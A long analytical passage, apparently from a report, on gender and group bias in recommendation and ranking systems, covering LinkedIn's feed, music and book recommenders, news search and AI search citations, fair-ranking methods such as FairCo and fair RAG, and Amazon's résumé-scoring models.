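In November 2026, LinkedIn described another retrieval system, Profile Relevance. A post qualifies only if someone outside the author's connections has already liked, commented on or shared it, according to Makhana Mornings' *LinkedIn’s AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026). Suppose 50 people outside the author's connections see a post, and each responds with a probability of 2% if the author is a man and 1.6% if she is a woman. The man's post has a 64% chance of qualifying and the woman's 55%. The gap shrinks as more people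 see the post, so this requirement mainly affects authors with small audiences.

Profile Relevance also compares posts with each reader's job title, company, industry, seniority and education (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*). This can produce a gender gap because men and women often work in different fields. About 57% of LinkedIn's users are men. Technology, finance and law are two to three times as common on the site as in American employment, while women are over-represented in teaching, care and retail. A good post about childcare may therefore find fewer interested readers than an equally good post about software. Such a gap might reflect sound matching, so it is weaker evidence of unfairness than a gap between two authors writing about the same subject.

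The women's own figures do not indicate a single cause. Michelle's impressions tripled but her engagements rose by only 27%, so her engagements per impression fell by more than half. A warmer response from readers can't easily explain her rise in impressions. Ranger's engagements rose slightly faster than her impressions, but she had changed only a setting that readers apparently don't see.

If readers' habits are the main cause, removing gender from the ranking will not end the disadvantage. Removing it also prevents LinkedIn from using a correction like the one in recruiter search, which requires data on each person's gender. Ayling told Rosseinsky that she wanted LinkedIn to consider how to give women a fair chance, not to boost all women's posts.

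### An experiment that could separate the causes

A proper test would recruit at least several hundred authors and have them write their posts in advance. The researchers would pair posts of similar length, topic and quality, then randomly choose which post in each pair appears under the author's usual profile and which under a changed one. They would also randomise the order and time of posting. Random assignment keeps authors from switching profiles after an unusually bad week. The researchers would publish every result to prevent selective reporting.

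Each author would change only one thing:

| Change | What could cause a difference in reach |
|---|---|
| A trivial profile edit | Editing a profile or taking part in the study |
| Gender setting | The ranking system's use of the setting |
| Name, pronouns and photograph | The ranking system, readers or both |
| Wording of the post | The ranking system, readers or both |

The trivial edit is a control, because any change to a profile might affect reach. Authors should not mention the experiment in their posts, and no reader should see two versions of the same text.

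To separate the system's effect from that of its readers, LinkedIn could score each post twice before anyone sees it, changing only the author's name in the model's input. Any difference in the score would come from the model. The company could then show the post to randomly chosen readers under different names and compare how often they respond. Outside researchers can't see the scores, but they could compare impressions in the first minutes, before many people have responded, with those over the following days.

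Smaller effects take more posts to detect. If impressions per post vary as much as the weekly totals in the earlier example, about 16 posts in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of reach. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 830. Single posts probably vary more than weekly totals. If their typical spread were a factor of four instead of two, detecting the 10% difference would take about 3,300 posts per condition. Pairing posts by the same author would reduce these numbers. A few viral posts can dominate an average, so researchers should compare medians or logarithms of impressions.

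No published study appears to have run such an experiment by early December 2026. Inman's *Manning Up On LinkedIn* (2026) describes another attempt by a single user, with one week of data. The independent audit by Behzad and colleagues covered recruiter search, not the feed.

LinkedIn has the means to investigate. Fortune (2020) reported that the company tested even changes to a page's background colour for unequal effects on different groups of users. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which LinkedIn let outside researchers analyse 70 million feed ranking events without seeing any individual's records. The audit covered industries and job advertisements rather than authors' gender. A similar audit could compare the reach of men and women who have similar followings and write about similar subjects, though it would still need random assignment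 to show what caused any gap.

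## Women artists and authors in music and book recommendation

Large records of what people listened to are public, so outside researchers can simulate how listeners' responses change a music recommender over time. They can't study the effect of readers' responses on women's LinkedIn posts this way, because they can't retrain LinkedIn's feed. For music, they train a recommender on the records, assume that listeners play what it suggests, retrain it on the result and repeat. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) ran this simulation for 20 rounds to see how it affects women artists.

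The researchers' data came from Last.fm, a service that logs what its members play. The larger of their two datasets covers about 120,000 listeners and more than a billion plays. They took artists' gender from MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia, and kept only solo artists listed as female or male, which left 15,055 women and 49,690 men. Their account for Utrecht University, *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists*, calls the lack of data beyond two genders a massive obstacle.

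### Where the first woman appears

The recommender uses alternating least squares (ALS), a common method that describes each listener and each artist by a few hundred numbers. ALS adjusts these numbers until a listener's numbers combined with an artist's predict whether the listener plays that artist. The recommender doesn't use gender.

Women made up 25.4% of the artists the recommender suggested, almost exactly their 25.3% share of past listening. But on average the first woman in a list appeared at position 7.8, while the first man appeared at position 1.6. In the smaller dataset, the averages were 9.3 for women and 1.7 for men.

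Ferraro and colleagues conclude that women and men do not get balanced exposure. If every list were a quarter women in random order, the first woman would appear in place 3.9 on average and the first man in place 1.3. In their results, both appear later than that. This suggests that the recommender is not simply pushing women down each list, because that would make the first man appear earlier.

Both delays make sense if some listeners get mostly men and others mostly women. Suppose 70% of listeners get lists with 10% women, and the other 30% get lists with 61% women, all in random order. The first woman would then appear at position 7.5 on average and the first man at 1.5, close to the real figures. Much of the gap may therefore come from differences in listeners' tastes rather than the order within each list. The gap would still be harmful, because most listeners in this example would rarely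 come across a woman.

### What nine musicians considered fair

Before designing a remedy, the researchers interviewed nine musicians, seven men and two women, who played styles from flamenco to hip-hop. Two of the nine were known worldwide and the rest nationally or regionally. Most objected to platforms steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that platforms should promote women's music.

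They differed on how much recommendations should change. One wanted women to make up half of all recommendations because they make up half of the world's population, but wanted the change to be gradual so that listeners would not react badly and leave. Another asked for 50% women and 20 to 30% local artists, as well as shares for other minorities. A musician who said "It is impossible to be impartial" took this as a reason to treat artists as equally as possible.

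The interviewers raised gender themselves, in follow-up questions, so the interviews are better evidence that musicians support recommending more women when asked than that it is their main concern. The musicians' two wishes can also conflict. One musician guessed that heavy metal has few women singers. If so, a metal fan's recommendations can include many more women only if some come from other genres, which is the steering that most of the musicians disliked.

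*Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, a 2025 study, found that Italian listeners sometimes mentioned artists' gender but had limited awareness that recommendations under-represent women.

### Twenty rounds of listening

Ferraro and colleagues' remedy is to re-rank the recommendations by moving every male artist down a fixed number of places, λ. With λ = 7, a man in second place drops to ninth, behind a woman in eighth. Seven places is slightly more than the original gap between the first man and the first woman.

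In each round of the simulation, every listener plays all ten recommended artists. The researchers add these plays to the records, retrain the model and produce new lists. Over the long term, λ = 7 balanced the positions of the first woman and the first man well. Women's share of recommendations rose much less. With λ = 7 it ended at about 27%, almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening, and with λ = 20 it ended at about 31%, a little over 6 points above. Both are well below the 50% that some of the musicians wanted.

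Accuracy, measured by a version of DCG and averaged over the rounds, fell by 2.2% for λ = 5, 4.9% for λ = 7, 6.7% for λ = 10 and 15.0% for λ = 20. Accuracy here means how well the lists predict plays that the researchers had held back from the original data. Recommending a woman whom a listener would have loved but never came across counts as a mistake, so the true loss to listeners could be smaller.

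The re-ranking also made fewer changes as the rounds went on, because the retrained model had begun to recommend more women by itself. This is the evidence for the title's claim to "break the loop". But the result depends on listeners playing everything they are offered. Real listeners skip songs, and if they skip songs by unfamiliar women more often, the model will learn less from the re-ranked lists.

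In *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, two of the researchers, Bauer and Ferraro (2023), later tested other remedies on the smaller dataset. They tried moving the highest-ranked woman to first place, alternating women and men, and averaging two models that had each trained on all the women but only half of the men. Each remedy improved women's positions immediately, but little changed over the 20 rounds that followed. Moving one woman to the top reduced ranking accuracy by 13%, although the top ten contained nearly as many correct artists as before.

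Bauer and Ferraro say that none of these strategies broke the feedback loop. The flat result is partly by design for two of them, because a rule that always alternates women and men gives women half of the places in every round. A more informative test would be to switch the re-ranking off after 20 rounds and see whether women keep their gains, but neither paper reports one.

Women's share also stayed roughly level when the researchers left the recommender alone, so the loop preserved the imbalance without making it worse. This is expected because the simulation assumes that listeners treat women and men alike and play each of the ten recommended artists once, regardless of rank, which rules out position bias. If women make up a quarter of the recommendations, they also get a quarter of the new plays.

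A real service may well widen the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines a model from the streaming service Deezer, applied to Spotify playlists. Its recommendations had a Gini coefficient of 0.87, where 0 means that all artists are recommended equally and 1 means that one artist gets every recommendation. The model also showed popularity bias and never recommended many of the rare songs. The analysis doesn't separate women from men, but earlier research cited by Ferraro and colleagues found the largest proportion of women among less popular artists, who would lose out. The pattern can differ among the most popular artists, though. In the larger Last.fm dataset, a list of the most popular solo artists was 32% women.

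### When equal exposure isn't enough

Research on social networks' "people you may know" suggestions describes a feedback loop that does widen the gap. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulates 1,000 members, 65% from a majority group and 35% from a minority, over 2,500 steps. Most of the researchers worked or had worked at LinkedIn.

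At each step, some members get a list of 20 people they might know. A member is more likely to connect with someone who has a large network, shares connections with her, or is similar to her. The model never uses group membership directly. Majority members start with networks 30% larger on average. Without intervention, the lead grows to 60%.

The researchers then required equal average exposure for the two groups, using much the same linear programme as Singh and Joachims. This worked by the usual measure, as the majority's share of exposure fell from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of members. But the majority's lead in connections kept growing, though more slowly. Minority members ended with about two more connections each than they would have had without the rule.

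One reason is that majority members have larger networks, so they use the suggestions more often. The other is that they are more likely to connect with the people they see. Akpinar and colleagues also tried a rule that equalises the average chance of gaining a connection from being recommended. The majority then got 65.4% of the connections that came from being recommended, almost exactly its share of members. But it still got 68.7% when both people in each new connection were counted, because its members were more often the ones looking at suggestions.

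In a simpler model, the problem arises even when everyone uses the site equally often. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and 35% of them belong to the minority. The site suggests existing members, favouring those with many connections, until the newcomer accepts one. Newcomers accept 75% of suggested members from their own group and 25% of those from the other.

Under equal exposure, 35% of the suggestions are minority members. From the acceptance rates:

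chance that a majority newcomer connects within her group = (0.65 × 0.75) / (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25) = 85%

chance that a minority newcomer connects within hers = (0.35 × 0.75) / (0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25) = 62%

Both groups prefer their own to the same degree, but the larger group has more newcomers to form connections and more members to receive them. With these probabilities, the formula that Akpinar and colleagues prove gives the minority 33.3% of all connections instead of 35%, and the average majority member 8% more connections than the average minority member. Without the exposure rule, that gap would be 13%. These long-run figures don't depend on how the network started, so a one-time boost for the minority would not change them.

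The comparison between freelancers and singers is imperfect, because singers do not gain listeners by browsing recommendations themselves. But for both groups, equal exposure may not bring equal results. If listeners play men's music more often, a model that learns from plays will keep rating women lower, and the re-ranking will have to stay on indefinitely.

### Women authors in readers' lists

Ekstrand and Kluver (2021), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, asked whether recommenders reproduce the gender balance of the authors people already read. They compared several algorithms over a single round of recommendation. The detailed figures are in a 2019 preprint of the article.

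They used records from Amazon, the reading community BookCrossing, and Goodreads, where readers keep track of books. They sampled 1,000 readers from each and produced 50 recommendations per reader. The table shows women's average share of the recommended books whose author's gender was known. The recommenders it covers learn from which books people read or rated, but not from how high the ratings were.

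| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' own profiles | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Books read by similar readers | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Books similar to those already read | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| ALS | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| BPR, trained to rank books a reader chose above others | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |

With ALS, women's share of the recommendations stayed within about a percentage point of their share in readers' profiles, as it did for music. With 1,000 readers, a difference that small could be chance. Recommending similar books raised women's share by more than 4 points on two sites and lowered it by 3 on Amazon, so the direction of the change depended on the data.

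Recommenders that learned from the ratings themselves did worse for women in most cases. On Goodreads, the method based on similar readers recommended 36% women to people whose profiles averaged 45% women. These recommenders would typically suggest more men than women to a reader who had read equal numbers of each.

The averages also hide large differences between readers. Most recommenders in the table followed each reader's habits fairly closely, so someone who read mainly women was recommended mainly books by women. A service whose average looks balanced can still recommend very few books by women to many readers.

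These results leave out many books because Ekstrand and Kluver matched authors to library records and did not guess gender from names or photographs. They could not identify the author's gender for 42% of the books in BookCrossing, 65% in Goodreads and 71% in Amazon. Of all Goodreads books, 13% had an author recorded as a woman and 22% had one recorded as a man. Even if every label is right, women could have written anywhere from 13% to 78% of the books. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the researchers don't know whether books by one gender are more likely to lack a label. Some of the recorded genders are also wrong, according to the documentation for their *Bookdata tools*.

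The researchers also tested reordering, using a program that built each list by taking the highest-ranked book that didn't worsen the imbalance between women and men. For the recommenders in the table, this reduced accuracy by 2 to 8%. Reordering to match each reader's own mix of women and men instead reduced it by at most 4%. The program always accepted books whose authors' gender was unlabelled, which probably limited the loss of accuracy. It also means that reordering doesn't help a woman whose gender is missing from the library records.

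### Which share is the right one?

Whether a list under-represents women depends on what share they should have. In the larger Last.fm dataset, 25.4% of recommendations were of women, and the data supports three answers to whether that is too few.

| Baseline | Women's share | Recommendations compared with the baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists in the catalogue | 23.3% | 1.09 times | Women get slightly more than their share |
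| Past listening | 25.3% | 1.01 times | Women get their share |
| Parity | 50% | 0.51 times | Women get about half their share |

The catalogue baseline gives the average woman artist as many recommendations as the average man. But it does not account for women who are missing from the catalogue because they could not get a recording contract or a publisher.

A baseline taken from listening partly measures the service's own past output, because people can only play what they have come across, and earlier recommendations influenced that. After 20 rounds with λ = 7, listening would include more women, so the baseline share of women would rise too. It would be lower if earlier recommendations had favoured men. Using listening as the baseline seems to respect what people want, but I would be wary of it for any service that has been recommending music for years.

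Parity's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on past exclusion, but it treats individual artists very differently. If women are 23.3% of artists and get half of the recommendations, the average woman gets 3.3 times as many as the average man. A male newcomer might reasonably object, particularly if famous women get most of the women's half.

Whether book recommendations seem to favour women depends on the baseline. On Goodreads, women wrote 37.7% of the books with known authors but received 48.2% of the ratings and other reader activity. The average reader's profile was 44.8% women, lower than the share of activity because very active readers count for more in the total. The ALS algorithm's recommendations were 43.7% women, which is more than women's share of the books but less than their share of activity or of the average profile. Compared with the US Library of Congress catalogue,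 where women wrote 22.7% of the books with known authors, the same recommendations would seem to favour women heavily.

Ekstrand and Kluver say their data can't show what women's share should be. The survey by Ekstrand and colleagues explains why more data of the same kind would not settle the question. It defines bias as a systematic departure from an intended target, and someone has to choose whether that target is the world as it is or the world as it would be without unjust discrimination.

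### Language models as recommenders

The choice of baseline matters just as much when people ask a language model what to read. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models to recommend academic papers and compared the recommended authors with those in the real literature. Men dominated both groups in almost identical proportions, so the study rejected the hypothesis that the models favour men. The same result would have counted as a large bias if the baseline had been an equal split between men and women.

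*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) had models pick references from sets of papers with a known mix of male and female authors. GPT-4o favoured men even when they were the minority. Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models favoured whichever gender was in the majority, and the preference generally grew stronger with larger sets. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but a preference for the majority is still worth checking for in them, because it could become self-reinforcing even without any preference for men. In a field with few women, a model with this preference would pick women's papers less often than their share of the field. If researchers then cited the papers it picked, the next model would learn from a literature in which women were cited less.

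Tests of language models as music recommenders have often measured fairness to listeners rather than to artists. *FairEval* (2025) varied details such as the listener's age, gender and religion in requests to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gave models a listener's gender, age, country and play counts and asked for ten more artists. Such tests can show whether women and men get equally good recommendations, but a model could pass them while recommending hardly any women artists.

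## News outlets and journalists in search and feeds

Researchers who study music and book recommendation can look up the gender of many artists and authors. The large audits of news search described here count outlets instead, so they show which newspapers and broadcasters people see, but not which journalists.

A high place in search results brings a news outlet readers, and with them advertising and subscriptions. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, cite figures showing that search engines supply 17% to 41% of news sites' traffic, depending on the country.

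### Which outlets Google shows

Hernandes and Corsi collected 221,863 results from the "News" tab of Google Search in Brazil, the UK and the US. In March 2024 they took popular searches from Google Trends and ran each one five times, three hours apart, with a clean browser. This gave them 143,976 results from 4,296 outlets. They collected the rest when they repeated the study in April and May, which confirmed the main findings on concentration.

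Across all searches, about 90 outlets, or 2.1%, supplied half of the results, while half of the outlets appeared five times or fewer. A single page of results still usually looked varied, and in 40% of searches no outlet appeared twice.

| Country | Outlets found | Results from the top four | Results from the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1,226 | 16% | 29% |
| UK | 1,478 | 21% | 36% |
| US | 2,189 | 12% | 21% |

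Higher places were more unequal still. The Gini coefficient was 0.82 when every result counted the same and 0.92 when higher places counted for more. (The paper also says that the top ten outlets in each country took 77% to 81% of the results weighted by position. Its figures imply that all ten had almost identical shares, which looks like a calculation error.)

The outlets that appeared most often were mainly popular national ones. The researchers measured popularity with Open PageRank, a public score modelled on Google's measure of a site's standing. In politics and general news, outlets had 14 more results for each extra point on this score, although popularity explained only 7% of the variation between outlets. Outlets that appeared often also had better reliability ratings, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for popularity. In the UK, the Daily Mail, which had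 a reliability score of 0.38 out of 1, appeared more often than the Guardian, which scored 0.75.

Some of this concentration reflects how much each outlet publishes. Each additional article on a topic was associated with a 10.4% greater chance that the outlet would appear in a search for it, so a large newsroom has an advantage even if Google treats every article alike. Google also favoured recent articles. Those in first place were 13.3 hours old on average, compared with 17.2 hours for those in sixth place or lower. This can help a small outlet that publishes quickly, since among the less popular outlets, those with more results had newer articles.

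Search results in the UK and the US leaned slightly further left than the articles national outlets published on the same topics. After allowing for popularity, the researchers found no link between an outlet's politics and how often it appeared. In the US, however, right-leaning outlets tended to appear slightly lower on the page.

### Popular outlets and prejudiced readers

Popularity bias and a preference for outlets that publish a lot both hold back a new local paper, whoever runs it, so none of these findings shows prejudice against a group of people. Ekstrand and colleagues note that unduly favouring well-known and well-funded providers can itself count as unfair, but they treat societal bias as a further problem.

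If past exclusion has left minority-owned outlets smaller and less well known, a system that favours popular outlets will rank them lower as a group, even if no reader avoids them. To test whether gender or race has a separate effect on ranking, an audit would have to compare outlets that are equally popular, prolific and quick to publish but differ in the gender or race of their owners or writers.

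Hernandes and Corsi did not record who wrote the articles, and the audits of AI search discussed below don't break down their results by journalist. So these studies provide no direct evidence on whether articles by women or by Black journalists rank lower than equally relevant articles by others.

Evidence on how readers judge bylines is mixed. In an experiment reported in *A woman's got to write what a woman's got to write* (2022), participants found news articles more credible when the byline was a man's. *Gender byline bias in sports reporting* (2022) concludes that audience perceptions can't justify discrimination in newsrooms, and Sui, Paul and colleagues (2024) write that, according to existing research, audiences don't penalise women reporters. Credibility ratings also don't measure clicks, since a reader may trust an article less and still open it.

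Any prejudice among readers would matter more if their behaviour affected the ranking, as it does in LinkedIn's feed. Hernandes and Corsi cite leaked documents, which Google confirmed as authentic, that suggest its search engine takes users' engagement into account.

### FairCo's correction for clicks

A news site that uses clicks to estimate what readers want also affects those clicks through its own ranking. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method, FairCo, that estimates relevance and allocates exposure at the same time.

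In one example, a news site's front page has 20 articles, ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning. Of the site's readers, 51% want only the right-leaning articles and 49% want only the left-leaning ones. Ranking by total clicks would start a feedback loop, because articles that got the first few clicks would move up the page and get more. Even if the site knew the true percentages, ranking by them would put all the right-leaning articles on top. By the usual formula for estimating exposure from rank, the left-leaning articles would then get 45% less exposure, although only 4% fewer readers want them.

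FairCo's estimate of relevance divides each click by the chance that the reader saw the article:

estimated relevance of article *d* = (1 / *n*) × sum over *n* readers of click(*d*) / chance of seeing(*d*)

Here click(*d*) is 1 if the reader clicked and 0 if not. The site uses the same division that recovered the plays a singer lost by being listed second, but applies it to each reader separately because an article's place can change.

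For example, suppose an article's weighted clicks add up to 48 after 99 readers, which gives an estimate of 48 / 99 ≈ 0.485. The hundredth reader gets a list with the article in third place, where she has a 0.5 chance of seeing it. If she clicks, the total rises by 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the estimate becomes 50 / 100 = 0.50. If she doesn't, the estimate falls to 48 / 100 = 0.48.

The estimate is right on average but unreliable for articles near the bottom. A click in twentieth place counts 4.4 times as much as one in first place, so a few chance clicks can change the estimate a lot. For an article that half of readers want, the site needs almost eight times as many readers to measure its relevance as precisely in twentieth place as in first. If nobody looks that far down, the method can't work, and Morik and colleagues suggest sometimes moving such articles up at random.

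### FairCo's controller

The rest of FairCo works like a thermostat, making a bigger correction when exposure is further from its target. For two groups, A and B, with A ahead, it calculates:

gap = exposure(A) / relevance(A) − exposure(B) / relevance(B)

The exposures are group averages over all readers so far, and the relevances are group averages of the estimates. An article *d* in group B then gets a higher ranking score:

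ranking score of *d* = estimated relevance of *d* + λ × *n* × gap

Here *n* is the number of readers so far, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.01, is the strength of the correction. Articles in group A get no addition. With more than two groups, FairCo compares each group with the one that is furthest ahead.

For the 20 articles, suppose the site already has accurate relevance estimates of 0.51 and 0.49. The right-leaning articles start on top, with an average exposure of 0.454 against 0.250 for the left-leaning ones. The gap is:

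0.454 / 0.51 − 0.250 / 0.49 = 0.38

After five readers, the addition for the left-leaning articles is 0.01 × 5 × 0.38 = 0.019, just short of the 0.02 they need. After six it is 0.023, which raises their score to 0.513, so the seventh reader sees them on top. This shrinks the gap enough to put the right-leaning articles back on top for the eighth reader. In the long run, the right-leaning articles lead for about 53% of readers, and the difference in exposure falls from 45% to 4%, in line with the difference in relevance.

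Morik and colleagues prove that once the relevance estimates have settled, the average gap shrinks towards zero in inverse proportion to the number of readers, however unfair the earlier rankings were. A small λ corrects the gap more slowly, but a large one can make the order swing back and forth. The proof does not cover cases where no ordering is unequal enough to meet the target, a limit that also affected the lottery for the six job applicants.

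### Tests on simulated readers

To test the method, the researchers took 30 real articles at a time from a dataset that rates political lean from −1 (left) to 1 (right). They simulated the readers, giving each a political lean and a degree of openness to other views. For example, a reader at 0.5 with an openness of 0.3 had a 61% chance of wanting an article at 0.2, but only a 0.4% chance of wanting one at −0.5. All readers saw the same ranking at any given time.

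The news tests used a version of FairCo that balances clicks instead of exposure. It replaces exposure with clicks in the formula for the gap, following Singh and Joachims' rule on impact. The paper reports the results mainly as charts:

- Sorting by raw clicks gave readers the least useful rankings and stayed unfair. The error in estimated relevance stuck at about 0.25, however many readers came.
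- Sorting by corrected clicks gave the most useful rankings, and the error approached zero. But the rankings were only slightly fairer, because a small lead in relevance still put one side on top.
- FairCo made the rankings much fairer and only slightly less useful.

In another test, a block of right-leaning readers arrived first, followed by an equally large block of left-leaning readers and then a balanced mix. Ranking by raw clicks preserved much of the lead created by the first block. After 3,000 readers, FairCo was the only method with low unfairness whatever the size of the blocks. It also did about as well as an adapted version of Singh and Joachims' linear programme, and it takes much less computation because it only sorts a list.

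The researchers then tested FairCo on personalised rankings of 100 films from five production companies. Each version achieved the kind of fairness it was designed for, again with a small loss of usefulness. But balancing clicks could make exposure less fair, so an operator has to decide which matters more.

These tests favoured the correction, because the simulated readers noticed articles with exactly the probabilities the method assumed. A real site has to estimate these probabilities, for example by swapping articles between places. If the site assumes that 50% of readers notice third place but only 40% do, an article that stays there gets an estimate 20% too low.

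### Why the correction leaves prejudice in place

Even with exact probabilities, the correction removes only position bias, as with the two singers. Suppose half of all readers would want a woman's article if they ignored the byline, but a fifth of readers skip women's bylines after seeing them. The article then gets an estimate of 0.40 instead of 0.50. More data won't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of 0.40 more precise.

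The version of FairCo determines what happens next. The table compares women with men whose articles are equally good, assuming that articles within each group are about equally relevant.

| What FairCo keeps in proportion to estimated relevance | Women's exposure, as a share of men's | Women's clicks, as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 80% | 64% |
| Clicks | 100% | 80% |

FairCo's own measure of unfairness is zero in both cases. If it balances exposure, women lose twice, because fewer readers see their articles and a smaller share of those readers click. If it balances clicks, the prejudice lowers both clicks and estimated relevance by a fifth, so the two effects cancel out and exposure is equal. But a real difference in relevance would cancel out in the same way, so this version protects women only by ignoring average differences in relevance between the groups.

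A news site could measure the prejudice by hiding bylines from a random half of its readers. If women's articles score 0.50 with those readers and 0.40 with the rest, while men's articles score the same with both, the site has good reason to divide the clicks on women's articles by 0.8 as well. This correction would rest on an experiment rather than on an assumption that the two groups are equally good.

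### Which outlets AI answers cite

Search companies increasingly answer questions with AI-written text and links to a few sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents and passes the top few to a language model, which uses them to write the answer.

The cut-off makes small differences in rank matter more. By the usual formula, a human reader gives the sixth document 8% less attention than the fifth. If the system passes along only five documents, the sixth gets no attention, and a fixed ranking leaves it out every time someone asks the same question.

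Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied more than 24,000 conversations between users and 12 AI search models from March to May 2025. Of the 366,087 citations, 9% led to news outlets. OpenAI's models gave 67% of their news citations to the 20 outlets they cited most, including 23% to Reuters. Google's models gave 32% to their own 20 most-cited outlets, and Perplexity's gave 29% to theirs.

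Left-leaning outlets received 15% to 26% of each company's news citations, and right-leaning ones received at most 1.2%, with political leaning judged by who shared the outlets' links on Twitter. Yang doesn't compare these shares with what the outlets published, so it's unclear from them whether the models left out relevant right-leaning articles. In 1,534 comparisons of two answers that both cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets was significantly linked to which answer users preferred. Companies might therefore be able to cite a wider range of outlets without making users like the answers less, though nobody compared the same answer with different sources.

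*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares citations with visits to news sites in up to 76 countries. To measure concentration, it squares each outlet's percentage share and adds up the squares, so ten equal outlets score 1,000 and five equal outlets score 2,000. The table shows the typical ratio between the citation and visit scores.

| AI system | Concentration of citations relative to visits | Countries where citations were more concentrated |
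|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 |

A ratio of 2.08 is like going from ten outlets with equal shares to fewer than five. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the AI systems weren't simply favouring the biggest sites. They agreed with one another more than their shared preference for popular sites would explain.

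The two studies disagree about which company's citations are most concentrated. Yang pooled real users' questions from around the world, while Carragher used mostly English questions from a commercial panel and compared outlets within each country. The rankings of companies are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

Carragher also estimates that concentration of news ownership would rise by 33% if all unpaid search traffic in the US went through Google AI Overviews and followed its citations. The comparable figure for the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery is 10%. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, because people click only about one AI citation in twenty, so an outlet can be cited often and still get few readers.

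When users asked in their country's language, AI systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Russia and China accounted for most of the effect.

### Whether the writer gets credit

AI systems can also fail to credit individual writers. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models nearly 8,000 quotations from Black and white men and women. They matched the groups by fame, using the number of Google results for each name. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author about a quarter of the time and were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group.

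The researchers also asked the models to summarise the context of each quotation, without asking who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named no author for 47% of white men's quotations and 64% of Black women's. When the prompt included the author's name among retrieved examples, it failed to name the right author for about 4% of each group's quotations. Llama 4 Maverick still failed for 15% of white men's quotations and 26% of Black women's.

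These were quoted writers rather than journalists, and the models were not searching the web. Still, the result suggests that giving a model the writer's name along with the text can remove most of the disparity in some systems but not in others.

### Varying the sources

A system that can cite only a few sources at a time could still cite different ones for different users. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) tested this idea with 12 combinations of search method and language model, allowing five documents per answer. A document counted as useful if giving it to the model improved the answer.

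They filled each place by a weighted lottery among the documents not yet chosen:

chance of choosing document *d* next = exp(score(*d*)^α) / sum over the remaining documents of exp(score^α)

The scores run from 1 to 2, and α controls how closely the lottery follows them. With two documents scoring 2 and 1.5, the higher-scoring one comes first 62% of the time when α = 1, 85% when α = 2, and almost always when α = 4.

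The researchers measured inequality of exposure from 0, for a completely random choice, to 1, for the same five documents every time. They then compared the answers with those from a fixed ranking. In a writing task that used news articles:

- With inequality between 0.8 and 1, answers were as good or better for all 12 combinations, though only two of the improvements were statistically significant.
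- Between 0.4 and 0.6, they were as good or better for 11 of the 12.
- Below 0.2, they were worse for all 12. Quality fell by 0.05 to 0.15, from starting values of 0.22 to 0.45.

A little randomness may help because documents with high search scores sometimes distract the model, while useful ones can sit just below the cut-off.

A source gains little if the model receives its document but doesn't use it. Kim and Diaz therefore used another model to check which documents supported each answer. Fairer retrieval generally spread credit for supporting the answers more evenly, but the models also used fewer of the documents they received. When only a few documents were very useful, the models could rely mostly on those, bringing back some of the inequality.

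The experiment used small, older language models, and the documents came from each user's own history, so rival outlets weren't competing to explain the day's news. About 31% of the documents in the news task were useful. The share would be far lower in a web search, so choosing documents at random would do more damage. Kim and Diaz also warn that if companies pay the sources behind an answer, varying the sources could mean paying for irrelevant documents.

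Retrieval can also affect the people and places an answer is about. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had language models write short articles and titles on cities, geography and military history, with and without retrieved documents. They compared accuracy between groups of topics, such as popular and unpopular ones, and found that retrieval widened the differences. An operator who varies the sources would therefore need to check the answers topic by topic, because answers about places that few outlets cover could be worse even when the average is good.

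## Résumé scoring and attempts to correct the score

LinkedIn re-ranks candidates, but an employer can instead try to correct the candidates' scores so that sorting by score gives a fair list. This requires knowing something about the bias, such as which group it affects and how large it is. Résumé screening is a good place to study the bias, because researchers can submit the same résumé under different names and compare the scores.

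### Amazon's recruiting models

From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that gave job applicants one to five stars. Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), is based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. The team made 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. The models recognised about 50,000 terms and learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

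By 2015, Amazon realised that the models favoured men for software and other technical jobs. They gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Common programming skills counted for little, while verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured", raised an applicant's rating. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a system that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

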